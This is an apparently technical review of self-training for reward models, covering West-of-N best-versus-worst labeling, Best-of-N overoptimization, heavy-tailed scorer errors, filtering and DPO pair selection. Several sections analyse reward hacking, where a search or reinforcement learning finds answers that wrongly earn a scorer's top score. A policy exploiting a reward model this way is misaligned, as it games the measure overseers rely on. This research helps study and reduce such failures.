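Accuracy on a test set can't settle the matter, because it is an average. A scorer could order 99.9% of test pairs correctly and be 98% sure of the wrong order on the rest. If people were certain of the right order on those pairs, ε would be 0.98 and the guarantee would be useless. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves a similar result about training a policy against a reward model. A low enough average error limits how badly the policy can perform, but for any fixed level of average error, there are realistic data distributions on which the policy can still perform badly.

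The normal example also breaks the assumption. Suppose people in that example always prefer the better answer, so that P* is either 0 or 1. At N = 64, about 1% of the labels are wrong even though the scorer gave them probabilities near 1, which puts ε close to 1. The theorem then guarantees nothing, yet 99% of the labels are right because the scorer is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives an ordering 99% probability, that ordering is correct 99% of the time. A few large errors do little harm if the search seldom selects those pairs, so the theorem's assumption is stronger than necessary. The accuracy of the labels depends on how reliable the scorer is on the pairs that the search selects, which test accuracy doesn't measure.

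### A rare answer that fools the scorer

Calibration can fail at extreme scores even when it looks fine at all others. In the normal example, suppose that 2% of the policy's answers contain something that wrongly earns the scorer's top score. In a summary, this might be a confident sentence about something that isn't in the post. The chance that a pool of N answers contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.98^N, and when it does, one of them becomes the preferred answer. If these answers are also worse than all the others, every pair from such a pool is labeled incorrectly.

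| N | Pools with a fooling answer | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 68% |
| 4 | 8% | 77% |
| 8 | 15% | 78% |
| 16 | 28% | 69% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |

At N = 2, which is equivalent to testing on random pairs, the defect lowers accuracy from 70% to 68%, a drop that a developer could easily miss. At N = 64, it lowers accuracy from 99% to 27%. The confidence filter wouldn't remove these pairs, because the scorer gives them high confidence.

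Label accuracy depends heavily on how bad the fooling answers are. If they are of average quality, the label is still right about 86% of the time when one of them gets the top score, because the lowest-scored answer of 64 is usually poor. Overall accuracy at N = 64 would then be about 90%. Best-versus-worst labeling tolerates such answers better than Best-of-N selection, which would give the user an average answer. But either answer in a pair can be misscored. If another 2% of answers are excellent but get the lowest score, 93% of pools of 64 contain at least one fooling answer or one of these.

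*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for Best-of-N selection. If two scorers differ only in the quality of the answers in their top share δ, the average quality of the selected answer can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full quality range. This bound gives the 73% in the table for δ = 0.02 and N = 64. A defect confined to the top share has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, which is 50 here. At N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, which contribute almost nothing to an average over ordinary pairs.

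### How real scorers err

The normal example assumes mild errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are normal and independent, expected quality always rises with score, though by less than the score itself. They then tested whether reward models behave this way. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and used the smaller ones to select answers, with N as high as 60,000. Quality, as scored by the large model, rose at first and then fell as N grew. They concluded that either the errors were not mild or something besides random error was involved.

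Whether a very high score indicates a good answer depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normal, very large errors are so rare that a very high score almost has to come from a good answer. But when errors are *heavy-tailed*, huge ones are much less rare, and a very high score is most likely the result of one. Gui and colleagues prove that, with independent heavy-tailed errors, the selected answer becomes no better than a random one as N grows. If the errors were heavy-tailed at the bottom as well, best-versus-worst labels would eventually be correct only half the time. In simulations with N up to 65,536, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that true quality kept rising with normal errors but never got clearly above zero with errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution.

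Even normal errors can do harm if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones, which seems plausible for a scorer that has seen few very strange answers. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, the scorer ordered 83% of pairs correctly, but the quality of its top choice still fell once N was large enough.

Measurements on real answers show that a larger N can make the selected answers better or worse. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a model that scored solutions picked better ones as the number of samples rose to 400, and then worse ones, apparently because the search began to find wrong solutions that it scored highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a small Llama model to generate answers and an open reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of selected answers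 that were correct fell from 79.3% at the best N to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% at the best N to 1.7% at N = 512.

Gui and colleagues found fewer failures. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. The answers in the top eighth of the scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. Three of those reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, made results worse even when choosing between only two answers, so large reward models can fail too. In a separate test with 256 answers to each problem, four reward models showed no clear decline on GSM8K or on a harder set of mathematics problems when they saw the question along with each answer. When they saw only the answers, one of them, Tulu, did best on the harder set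 at N = 4, and the share of its selected answers that were correct had fallen by six points by N = 256.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the amount of selection a reward model can usefully support grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons in its training data. A pool size that is safe with one reward model may therefore be too large for another. All of these studies measured the quality of the top answer, not the labels on pairs, and for the reason given above the labels should stay reliable at somewhat larger pool sizes.

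### What the absence of a downturn shows

Pace and colleagues warned that a large N could amount to hacking the scorer, but they saw no drop in label accuracy or in the retrained model's performance up to N = 64.

Exploits that are both common and severe were probably absent on TL;DR. If 2% of the policy's summaries had been bad but scored highly, as in the table, label accuracy would have peaked around N = 8 and collapsed by N = 64. GPT-4's judgments would have revealed this, unless GPT-4 also overrated those summaries. The retrained model's accuracy on human pairs also kept rising with N, which would be hard to explain if most of its new labels were wrong.

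Rarer summaries that fool the scorer could have been present. If one summary in a thousand fools it, only 6% of pools of 64 contain one, and the falling error rate on all the other pairs could easily hide their effect. At N = 1,000, 63% of pools would contain one. Gui and colleagues prove that results up to a given N can never rule out a later decline. In one of their simulations, where errors were only slightly heavier-tailed than normal, quality rose all the way to N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to that of a random answer.

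The conditions on TL;DR also made it fairly easy to label pairs correctly. The summaries were at most 128 tokens long, roughly 100 words, which leaves less room for strange answers than an essay or a program does. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 made unusual answers rarer still. The policy also had not yet been through reinforcement learning, which rewards any answer that scores well, including those the reward model overrates. If that training raised the share of overrated answers from 0.1% to 5%, the share of pools with at least one of them at N = 64 would rise from 6% to 96%.

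Pace and colleagues suggest training several scorers and discarding the pairs they are uncertain about. This should help when only one scorer overrates an answer, but not when all of them learned the same mistake from the same data. Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of answers that differ from the policy's usual ones. On GSM8K, this reduced the drop in accuracy between the best N and N = 512 from 7.7 points to 1.5. On BigBench-Hard, where the component that detects unusual answers had no training examples, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

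## Why would a model gain anything from its own labels?

Training a model on all of its own predictions should leave it unchanged. To improve, it needs something besides those labels, such as new answers, human comparisons or a more accurate kind of scorer. With the right additions, the gains can be large. In one experiment, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that started with a sixteenth of the human labels scored two points lower than one trained on all of them.

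### The fixed point

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating answer B, and a developer trains the model to predict 70%. The model's prediction already minimizes the loss, so training on this label doesn't change the model.

Developers usually round the prediction to a plain "A wins", so training pushes the 70% towards 100%, even though A was already ahead. The model can easily fit such labels more closely by doubling every score. For the two best egg answers from the first section, the gap would grow from 0.7 to 1.4 and the predicted chance from 67% to 80%. Doubling lowers the loss on every pair but doesn't change which answer scores higher, so accuracy stays the same. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) proves that scaling up the outputs in this way can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

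A model in this state is at a *fixed point*, meaning another round of training would not change its decisions. In practice, the model learns the labels imperfectly, which may be why ordinary self-training made the TL;DR reward model slightly worse.

### Keeping only the surer labels

The usual remedy is to discard the labels the scorer is least confident about. The remaining labels are right more often, and training on clear cases may help the model judge close ones. For example, if summaries that name the wrong person lose many clear comparisons, the retrained model may give that error more weight in close comparisons.

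A confidence threshold doesn't guarantee improvement, however. Oymak and Gulcu study a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, and give it unlimited unlabelled examples. If the examples come from a single normal distribution with no gap between the two classes, the retrained classifier makes the same decisions as the old one, whatever the threshold. This is because the old weights still fit the labels best after the low-confidence examples are discarded.

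The same reasoning applies to best-versus-worst pairs. The scorer in the previous section's normal example orders 70% of random pairs correctly, and 99% of pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scored answers out of 64. Suppose its errors come from a fixed bias toward longer answers, and that length and quality vary independently among the policy's answers. The top answer will tend to be both good and long, and the bottom answer both poor and short. A retrained model that uses the same features will fit these labels best by weighting quality and length as the scorer does. It will still order only 70% of random pairs correctly, even though 99% of its training labels were right. A larger N doesn't help, because it widens the gaps in quality and length together.

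Self-training can improve a classifier when the examples fall into separate groups, as solutions to a mathematics problem do when they are either right or wrong. Oymak and Gulcu prove that it can then move the classifier much closer to the true boundary, provided that the gap between groups is wide enough and the first classifier is good enough. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) similarly proves that self-training from a good enough first labeller can reach nearly the lowest possible error using only unlabelled examples. But without true labels, self-training tends to find the widest gap in the data, so if answers divide more sharply into long and short than into good and bad, the model may learn to judge length.

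Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested filtering in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, using reward models that started with 15% of the human labels. They first kept pairs in which the model gave one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. Over three rounds, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points across three models and four datasets, and ended 0.3 points below that of models trained on all the human labels. The first round added 4.5 points on average. The second added the least and made one model worse, apparently because the models had little left to learn from the clear pairs. In the third round, they also kept pairs of two good or two bad answers if the ratings differed by at least 30 percentage points, and accuracy rose again.

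### Covering answers that the human data lacks

A reward model is fitted to the answers it was trained on, so human-labeled pairs become less useful as the policy changes. Adding the current policy's answers to the training data fits the model better to the answers it will have to score, even if an existing scorer provides the labels.

New answers can also help to correct wrong labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies networks trained to fit pseudo-labels and to give similar inputs the same label. If most of the answers that resemble a mislabelled one have correct labels, the network can learn the correct label for that answer too. The proof assumes that any small set of examples has many close neighbours outside it, and that examples from different classes are rarely neighbours. The correction can fail when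 errors are systematic. For example, if the scorer overrates every summary that confidently states a made-up fact, the neighbours of a mislabelled summary have the same wrong label.

Using new examples in each round of self-training also helps. In Oymak and Gulcu's simulations, three rounds with new unlabelled examples each time did noticeably better than 20 rounds on the same ones.

### Using a scorer with an advantage

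The labels can carry new information if the scorer is better than the model it trains. West-of-N's pairwise scorer is better than the pointwise model that learns from it. The retrained model can benefit as long as the labels are consistent with ranking responses on a single scale, but if transfer from the scorer is the only source of improvement, the scorer's accuracy limits the model's.

A scorer can also have more information than the model it trains. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a language model learns from a slowly updated copy of itself that is also given a candidate answer and the reasoning behind it. This raised the model's average score by 10.2 points, compared with 3.1 when the copy was given neither and 5.2 when the generated examples were not filtered. The model was trained to solve problems, not to compare answers, but a judge that writes out its reasons before deciding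 may have a similar advantage over a reward model that scores an answer directly.

### Restarting from fresh weights

If training continues from the weights that produced the labels, the model's scores already match all of them. A fresh model has to learn the labels from scratch, and it usually picks up broad patterns before isolated exceptions. If the labeling mistakes are scattered, the fresh model may never learn them. But a general bias toward long answers is a broad pattern, so training a fresh model is unlikely to remove it.

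Oymak and Gulcu show something similar for training that stops early. Even with no gap between the classes, a single training step improves their classifier because it gives more weight to the features that vary most. In their example, the true signal lies in the direction of greatest variation. If answers differed mainly in length, the same step would give more weight to length.

The evidence for restarting the model each round comes mainly from image recognition. In *Curriculum Labeling*, Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021) name restarting as one of two key factors in their results, because it stops errors from carrying over between rounds. A related precaution is to stop updating the labeller. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a mathematics model learned from the majority vote of its own answers. When the labels changed along with the model, training could collapse,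 because it rewarded agreement even on wrong answers. Labels from a fixed earlier checkpoint led to similar performance and more stable training.

### Mixing in true labels

Human-labeled pairs limit how closely the retrained model can copy its scorer. If the scorer overrates long answers but people often chose the shorter one, a model that copies the scorer will fit the human labels poorly. The human pairs can correct only the mistakes they cover, so a thousand comparisons of summaries won't correct a scorer's errors about computer code.

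Human labels contain mistakes, and a model trained on them can average some of them out. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) studies a classifier that trains on randomly corrupted labels, replaces them with its own predictions, and trains again. The predictions can contain fewer errors than the original labels because each one draws on many examples. Retraining helps more as the original labels get closer to random.

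A developer can also use human labels to choose the confidence threshold. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this for a model that labels the failures of AI agents, allowing at most 10% of the accepted labels to be wrong. In each of six batches, at most 4.1% of them were wrong.

### Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined several of these remedies in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. Their method labels existing pairs instead of sampling many answers and searching for extremes. In the main experiments, they took about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets, hid most of the labels and trained a pairwise model on the pairs that were still labelled. This model then labelled the other pairs. They kept the pairs whose labels the model gave at least 80% probability, added them to the human-labelled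 pairs and trained again. They did this three times. The published algorithm continues from the previous round's weights, but in the experiments each round restarted from the original language model.

In another experiment, PairRM, a small existing reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, learned only from its own labels on a separate set of 990,000 pairs. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

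| Model | Human labels used | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| PairRM | None | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between the starting Llama model and the one trained on all the labels. For Gemma it closed 76%, nearly all of it in the first two rounds. Llama trained on a quarter of the human labels, without self-training, reached 83.7%, so three rounds of self-training helped about as much as quadrupling the human labels. Llama's self-training started from a sixteenth of the labels because He and colleagues expected little further gain if it started from a quarter. A developer who already has plenty of labels should therefore expect a smaller gain.

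By the third round, Llama's own labels outnumbered the human ones by seven to one. Shen and colleagues had seen accuracy fall at that ratio when they tested machine-made pairs on QA Feedback, but here it kept rising. One reason may be that the labels that passed the 80% threshold were right more than 80% of the time. Before self-training, Gemma was underconfident, meaning its predictions were right more often than its probabilities implied. After three rounds, its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely.

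PairRM's improvement is harder to explain. Its training data included no human labels, and the scorer had the same form as the retrained model. PairRM presumably also restarted from its own weights, which already agreed with the labels. The remaining possible explanations are the threshold and the new answers.

Most of PairRM's gain came from safety questions, where its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. He and colleagues suggest that its original training included too little safety data and that the unlabelled pairs filled the gap. But PairRM labelled those pairs itself, when it was still wrong on most of the benchmark's safety questions. The explanation works only if its confident labels were much more accurate than that, and He and colleagues did not measure this. PairRM's score could also have risen because it came to prefer cautious answers in general.

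### The fall in Chat Hard

One part of RewardBench, Chat Hard, contains pairs in which the worse answer is easily mistaken for the better one. The smaller models lost accuracy there:

| Model | Original language model | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.3 | 40.8 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 50.0 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
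| PairRM | – | 53.3 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 43.0 | – |

He and colleagues attribute the fall to length. They argue that a small model has too little capacity to handle both the ordinary Chat questions, which favour longer answers, and Chat Hard, which favours simpler ones. Scores well below 50% do suggest that the model consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer.

For Gemma, however, the damage came from the human labels. Its accuracy fell by 14 points before self-training began and then hardly moved, and training on all the human labels didn't repair it. Llama's accuracy also fell before self-training but recovered during it. Only PairRM got worse by learning from its own labels. It lost ten points on Chat Hard and gained about one on Chat, a difference that limited capacity alone seems unlikely to explain. A direct test would compare each model's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is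 longer and on pairs where it is shorter.

### PerSPL

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies self-training to reward models that predict individual users' preferences. Each user supplies 9 to 150 labelled comparisons, and all users share a larger pool of unlabelled answers. The method labels single answers as good or bad for a particular user, so it needs scores that are comparable across prompts.

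The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores in each pair. A reward model could give the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt scores of 101 and 100, and those to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, yet any threshold between 1 and 100 would count both answers to the first prompt as good and both answers to the second as bad. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. In this example, the scores in both pairs would ideally become 0.5 and −0.5.

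PerSPL then recalibrates the scores, using only the user's labelled comparisons to estimate how likely the user would be to choose an answer with a given score. It labels the answers it is confident about and ignores the others. Before the next round, it resets the reward model to random weights and trains it on the human comparisons and the new labels together.

PerSPL had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets among the eight methods tested. For users included in the main training, it scored 71.6% on HelpSteer2, a set of answers rated by people, against 70.7% for the next-best method. On comparisons from real users of Chatbot Arena, it scored 83.0% against 81.3%.

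Only part of this lead comes from self-training. On HelpSteer2 and TL;DR, adding the unlabelled answers raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for those users and by at most 0.6 points for new users. Without the penalty on average scores, adding the same answers lowered accuracy for the first group by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

Effectively removing the confidence filter lowered the score by only 0.19 points in the one setting tested. The source of the answers mattered more. In an experiment where Xu and colleagues deliberately flipped 20% of the human labels, self-training added 3.2 points when the unlabelled answers came from the same six language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 points when they came from two other models. The unlabelled answers therefore probably need to resemble the ones the reward model will have to judge, and unfamiliarity alone does not make them useful.

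PerSPL gives little evidence about whether fresh weights help, because it resets only a small layer on top of a frozen eight-billion-parameter reward model, and Xu and colleagues did not test a version without the reset.

### What best-versus-worst selection relies on

West-of-N combines more certain labels, answers from the current policy, a more accurate scorer, and human-labeled pairs, so it is hard to tell where the gain comes from.

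The failure at N = 2 shows that the last three aren't sufficient without selection. The example with length and quality shows that selection may not be sufficient by itself either.

Pace and colleagues could use data they already had to test whether West-of-N's gain comes from confident labels or from covering the policy's own answers. Their scorer could relabel the half of the human-labelled pairs that they set aside, and they could keep only the most confident labels, as He and colleagues did. If this improved the reward model as much as West-of-N, the more confident labels would explain the gain. If West-of-N did better on new human-labelled pairs from the current policy, training on the policy's own answers would contribute too.

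Another test uses pairs of the policy's answers that the scorer confidently ranks in the opposite order from human judges. If the retrained model has only copied its scorer, it should get nearly all of these pairs wrong too. If training on human pairs, or on similar pairs that were labelled correctly, has corrected some of the scorer's mistakes, it should get some of them right. Overall accuracy can't show this, because the retrained model could make as many new mistakes as it fixes.

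## How large should N be, and should the loser be the very worst answer?

A large N is most useful when pairs are scarce or the scorer makes mistakes. In tests on reward models, using the worst answer as the loser has worked at least as well as using a random one. For policies trained with DPO, however, a moderately bad answer works better as the loser than the very worst answer of a large sample.

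### The score a reward model learns

Suppose a developer samples two separate pools of N answers to a prompt, then takes the best answer in the first pool as the winner and the worst in the second as the loser. Real pairs come from a single pool, but using two makes the learned score easy to work out.

Take two particular answers, a and b. Let best(a) be the chance that a comes out best in a pool, and worst(a) the chance that it comes out worst. The pair "a beats b" then appears with probability best(a) × worst(b), and "b beats a" with probability best(b) × worst(a). Among the pairs that contain both answers, a wins this share:

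best(a)·worst(b) / [best(a)·worst(b) + best(b)·worst(a)] = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r(y) = log[best(y) / worst(y)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the log ratio as the score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that independently drawn winners and losers always lead to such a score. Given unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to represent this score will learn it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, by the same researchers, applies this result to Best-of-N pairs and proves that the learned score ranks answers in the same order as the scores used to pick the winners and losers.

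The order survives, but the distances don't. Suppose the policy writes each of the four egg answers from the first section a quarter of the time, and N is 4:

| Answer | Scorer's score | Chance of being best | Chance of being worst | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 68.4% | 0.4% | 5.2 |
| B | 1.4 | 25.4% | 5.9% | 1.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 5.9% | 25.4% | −1.5 |
| D | −0.9 | 0.4% | 68.4% | −5.2 |

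The scorer gave A a 67% chance of beating B. The retrained model would give it 98%, because B beats A only when the first pool contains no A and the second contains only A. The learned score depends on N, how the answers rank and how often the policy writes each one, but not on how far apart the scorer placed them. The 98% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a person would prefer A.

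Longer answers rarely repeat, which simplifies the formula. Let F be an answer's quantile, the share of the policy's answers that score lower. An answer is the best in its pool if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability F^(N−1). It is the worst if they all score higher, which has probability (1 − F)^(N−1). The learned score is therefore

r = (N − 1) · log(F / (1 − F))

A median answer scores 0 at any N. An answer at the 90th percentile has F = 0.9 and log 9 is about 2.2, so it scores 6.6 when N is 4 and 138 when N is 64. A gap of 6.6 already corresponds to a 99.9% chance of winning.

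If the loser is a random answer, the same reasoning gives a score of (N − 1) · log F, plus a constant. This score separates bad answers from one another much more than good ones. At N = 4, the scores at the 1st and 10th percentiles differ by 6.9, but those at the 90th and 99th differ by only 0.3. With the worst answer as the loser, both gaps are 7.2.

### One pool instead of two

When both answers come from the same pool, the winner always has the higher score, so if "A over B" appears in the data, "B over A" never does. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 100% chance of beating B only if the gap between their scores is infinite, so no finite scores fit these pairs exactly. Training can always lower the loss a little more by spreading the scores further apart.

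The researchers deal with this by capping the scores. They prove that the best capped model for one-pool data approaches the best capped model for two-pool data as N grows. The average squared difference between the two models' score gaps is at most c/(N − 1) when the loser is picked at random and c·ρ^N when it is the worst answer, where c is a constant in each case and ρ is below 1.

The second bound is much looser than it looks. In the proof, 1 − ρ is the chance of sampling the single best or worst answer the policy could write, whichever is rarer. If that chance is one in a million, ρ^64 is still 0.99994, so the bound barely shrinks. The constants also grow exponentially with the cap, which has to be high for the model to represent scores like 138.

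Direct calculation shows that the two-pool formula is a rough guide to real pairs at N = 2 and a good one at N = 64. When the winner comes from one pool of two answers and the loser from another, the winner scores below the loser one time in six. With pools of four, this happens one time in 70. For larger pools of answers that never repeat, the one-pool and two-pool data differ in about 0.27/N of the pairs, or 0.4% at N = 64.

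### Wider gaps, fewer comparisons

A larger N has two opposite effects on how easily a reward model learns the right order. The table shows both effects when no answer repeats.

| N | Learned gap between a 90th-percentile answer and a median one | Winners from the middle half of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 31% |
| 8 | 15 | 10% |
| 16 | 33 | 1% |
| 64 | 138 | 1 in 100 million |

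Wide gaps help because a model trained on limited data gets every score slightly wrong, and an error reverses the order of two answers only if it is larger than the gap between them. But as N grows, middling answers disappear from the data. When the loser is the worst of the pool, the figures in the last column apply equally to losers, so at N = 64 nearly every pair consists of an excellent answer and a terrible one.

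Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity they call *connectivity*. For two reward models, they divide how much the models' score gaps differ on the training pairs by how much they differ on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio across all the models that training could produce. If it is close to zero, two models can agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, so the training data can't show which one is right.

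With the worst losers and N = 64, two models that differ only on the middle half of the answers would agree on almost every training pair. Random losers avoid this because half of them come from the middle. If the test pairs are random pairs of the policy's answers, connectivity with independently drawn random losers cannot fall below about one half for any N, because the average squared difference on training pairs is at least the variance among the losers, and on random pairs it is twice that variance. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* does not prove that connectivity falls to zero for either kind of loser, but it reports that measured connectivity declined as N grew.

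Leaving out middling answers matters more for some reward models than for others. A model that learns from extreme pairs that factual errors are bad will also penalize errors in middling answers, but it won't learn distinctions that are absent from those pairs. For example, if the best and worst answers always differ in correctness, the model gets little training in choosing between two correct answers with different tones.

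The researchers combine the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy, which they prove for independent random losers. The bound subtracts an error term proportional to

(complexity of the learning problem, given n pairs) / (N² × connectivity)

The numerator shrinks as the number of pairs n grows. With few pairs it is large, so the N² in the denominator reduces the error considerably. With many pairs the error is already small, so widening the gaps reduces it little further, while the lost comparisons can still do harm.

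### Choosing N by what is scarce

The paper's first design rule is therefore to use a large N when preference labels are scarce, to get more out of each pair, and a small N when labels are easy to get, so that the same amount of sampling produces more pairs.

The researchers first tested the rule on synthetic data with 16 items and a small neural network as the true reward. Larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. Those pairs had independent random losers, so lost connectivity may not fully explain this result. When gaps are very wide, nearly every label is predictable, so the model learns little from it.

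Their test with real answers to the UltraFeedback prompts supported only part of the rule, because small N caught up with large N but never overtook it. The researchers suggest that connectivity matters less there because the test pairs are not spread evenly over all possible answers. Another possible reason is that they trained only a linear layer on a frozen language model, which has less freedom to score middling answers separately. Answers from Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models showed broadly the same pattern, but the results were noisier when there were few pairs.

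The advice for scarce labels also depends on how people do the labelling. Finding the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. The researchers give the number as log₂ N, which is four for N = 16, but that counts the rounds rather than the comparisons. If people had found the winners in the UltraFeedback test by comparing two answers at a time, the 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would have needed 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the N = 2 set that gave the same accuracy. A large N therefore saves human effort only where people can pick out the best answer at a glance, as the researchers suggest they can with images.

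The rule assumes that every label is correct. Under that assumption, it seems to recommend a small N for self-labelled pairs, because labelling them takes only machine time. With West-of-N's imperfect scorer, however, N = 2 did harm. Until a scorer is very accurate, getting correct labels matters more than sampling fewer answers.

### Choosing which answers go into the pool

The second design rule concerns the mix of answers the policy produces. The gap between two answers grows with the share of the policy's output that ranks between them, which the researchers call the *between mass*. A developer who can change that mix can therefore widen the gaps that matter most for a task.

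Suppose a harmful answer is at the 5th percentile and a dull but acceptable one is at the 10th. With the worst answer as the loser and N = 4, the formula gives them scores 2.2 apart. If the developer adds mediocre answers until the acceptable one is at the 30th percentile and the harmful one is still at the 5th, the gap grows to 6.3.

To test this, the researchers made answers from one band of scores more or less common before drawing pools of four. They trained reward models on 512 pairs whose losers were chosen at random, and repeated each run ten times. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, accuracy improved most when low-scoring answers became more common and fell substantially when high-scoring answers became more common. The rule predicts this, since the test depends on telling harmful answers from acceptable ones.

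On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, accuracy rose when mid-scoring answers became rarer and fell when high-scoring answers became more common. The researchers attribute this to the policy's usual score range. Most of its answers already scored around 25, while the wrong answers in the test averaged about 15, so the useful answers to add were those scoring below that range. On UltraFeedback, making middle- and high-scoring answers rarer also helped. These results fit the rule, but predicting which score range to thin out from the rule alone would have been hard, so a developer would probably have to try several.

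### When the scorer is the oracle

The theory assumes an oracle that always picks the truly best and worst answers. In self-labelling, the scorer replaces the oracle. The proofs don't require the oracle's scores to match human preferences, so the theorems still hold if the scorer's scores replace the true ones. The retrained model then recovers the scorer's ranking, including its mistakes. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, which is an inference from its theorems.

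If the inference is right, N affects how quickly the model learns the scorer's ranking and how confident it becomes, but not which ranking it learns. This agrees with the earlier example of a scorer biased towards long answers, where a larger N didn't remove the bias. The argument applies to a flexible model with unlimited pairs from the scorer. Adding human-labelled pairs, or using a model that can't represent the scorer's preference, could lead to a different ranking.

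The experiments can't test this, because they measure agreement with the oracle. On UltraFeedback, one reward model labelled both the training and the test pairs, so a perfect copy of it would have scored 100%. On GSM8K, the researchers had an answer key and found that the reward model often scored wrong solutions above correct ones. They kept only test pairs in which it scored the correct solution at least two points higher, which removed the cases where it was wrong.

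### Where to take the rejected answer for DPO

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, asked the same two questions about policies trained with DPO. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sampled up to 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and scored them with a fixed reward model, ArmoRM. They then measured how often a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers to the 805 questions in the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, correcting for length.

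Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers stopped helping as the number of samples grew. The base version of Llama showed no steady gain between 5 and 200 samples, and the other three policies ended below their peak performance. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.8% before DPO. The last column gives the results when the lowest-scored answer was replaced with one about two standard deviations below the prompt's average score.

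| Answers per prompt | Highest against lowest (%) | Highest against two standard deviations below average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9 | – |
| 5 | 45.2 | – |
| 20 | 46.9 | – |
| 60 | 43.0 | – |
| 200 | 43.1 | 48.1 |
| 400 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

Increasing the pool from two answers to five added 13 points, so a larger pool helps a lot at first. When the best answer was paired with the worst, the ordinary method gained nothing useful from pools larger than about 20.

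To find better pairs, the team picked seven positions in each prompt's distribution of scores: the lowest, the highest, the average, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the average. They trained a policy from each of the four starting models on each of the 21 possible pairings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a winner two standard deviations above the average with a loser two below gave a win rate of 48.18%, about three points higher than using the best and worst of five. Pairs whose scores were too close did badly, with a winner two standard deviations above the average and a loser one above giving 34.6%.

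The exact position of the loser seems to matter less than avoiding both extremes. With 400 samples and the highest-scored answer as the winner, a loser two standard deviations below the average score gave 49.1%, one standard deviation below gave 48.3%, and at the average gave 48.2%. The lowest-scored answer gave 42.0%, and an answer one standard deviation above the average gave 42.3%. On 805 questions, a difference of about one point could easily be chance, but a difference of six points is less likely to be.

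Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. Training on the highest and lowest answers reached the lowest loss of the six sets of pairs they tracked, yet led to worse answers. They argue that the difference in reward between the extremes grows with the number of samples until the loss flattens and there is little left to learn. But those rewards come from ArmoRM, and the DPO loss doesn't use them. It uses how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. The difference in reward also changes too little to explain the result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 200 answers are about 5.5 standard deviations apart, while the highest answer and one two standard deviations below the average are about 4.7 apart. A more likely cause is that the very worst answers are unusual, perhaps garbled or in the wrong language, so the policy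 can learn to avoid them without getting better at anything else. The team didn't test this explanation.

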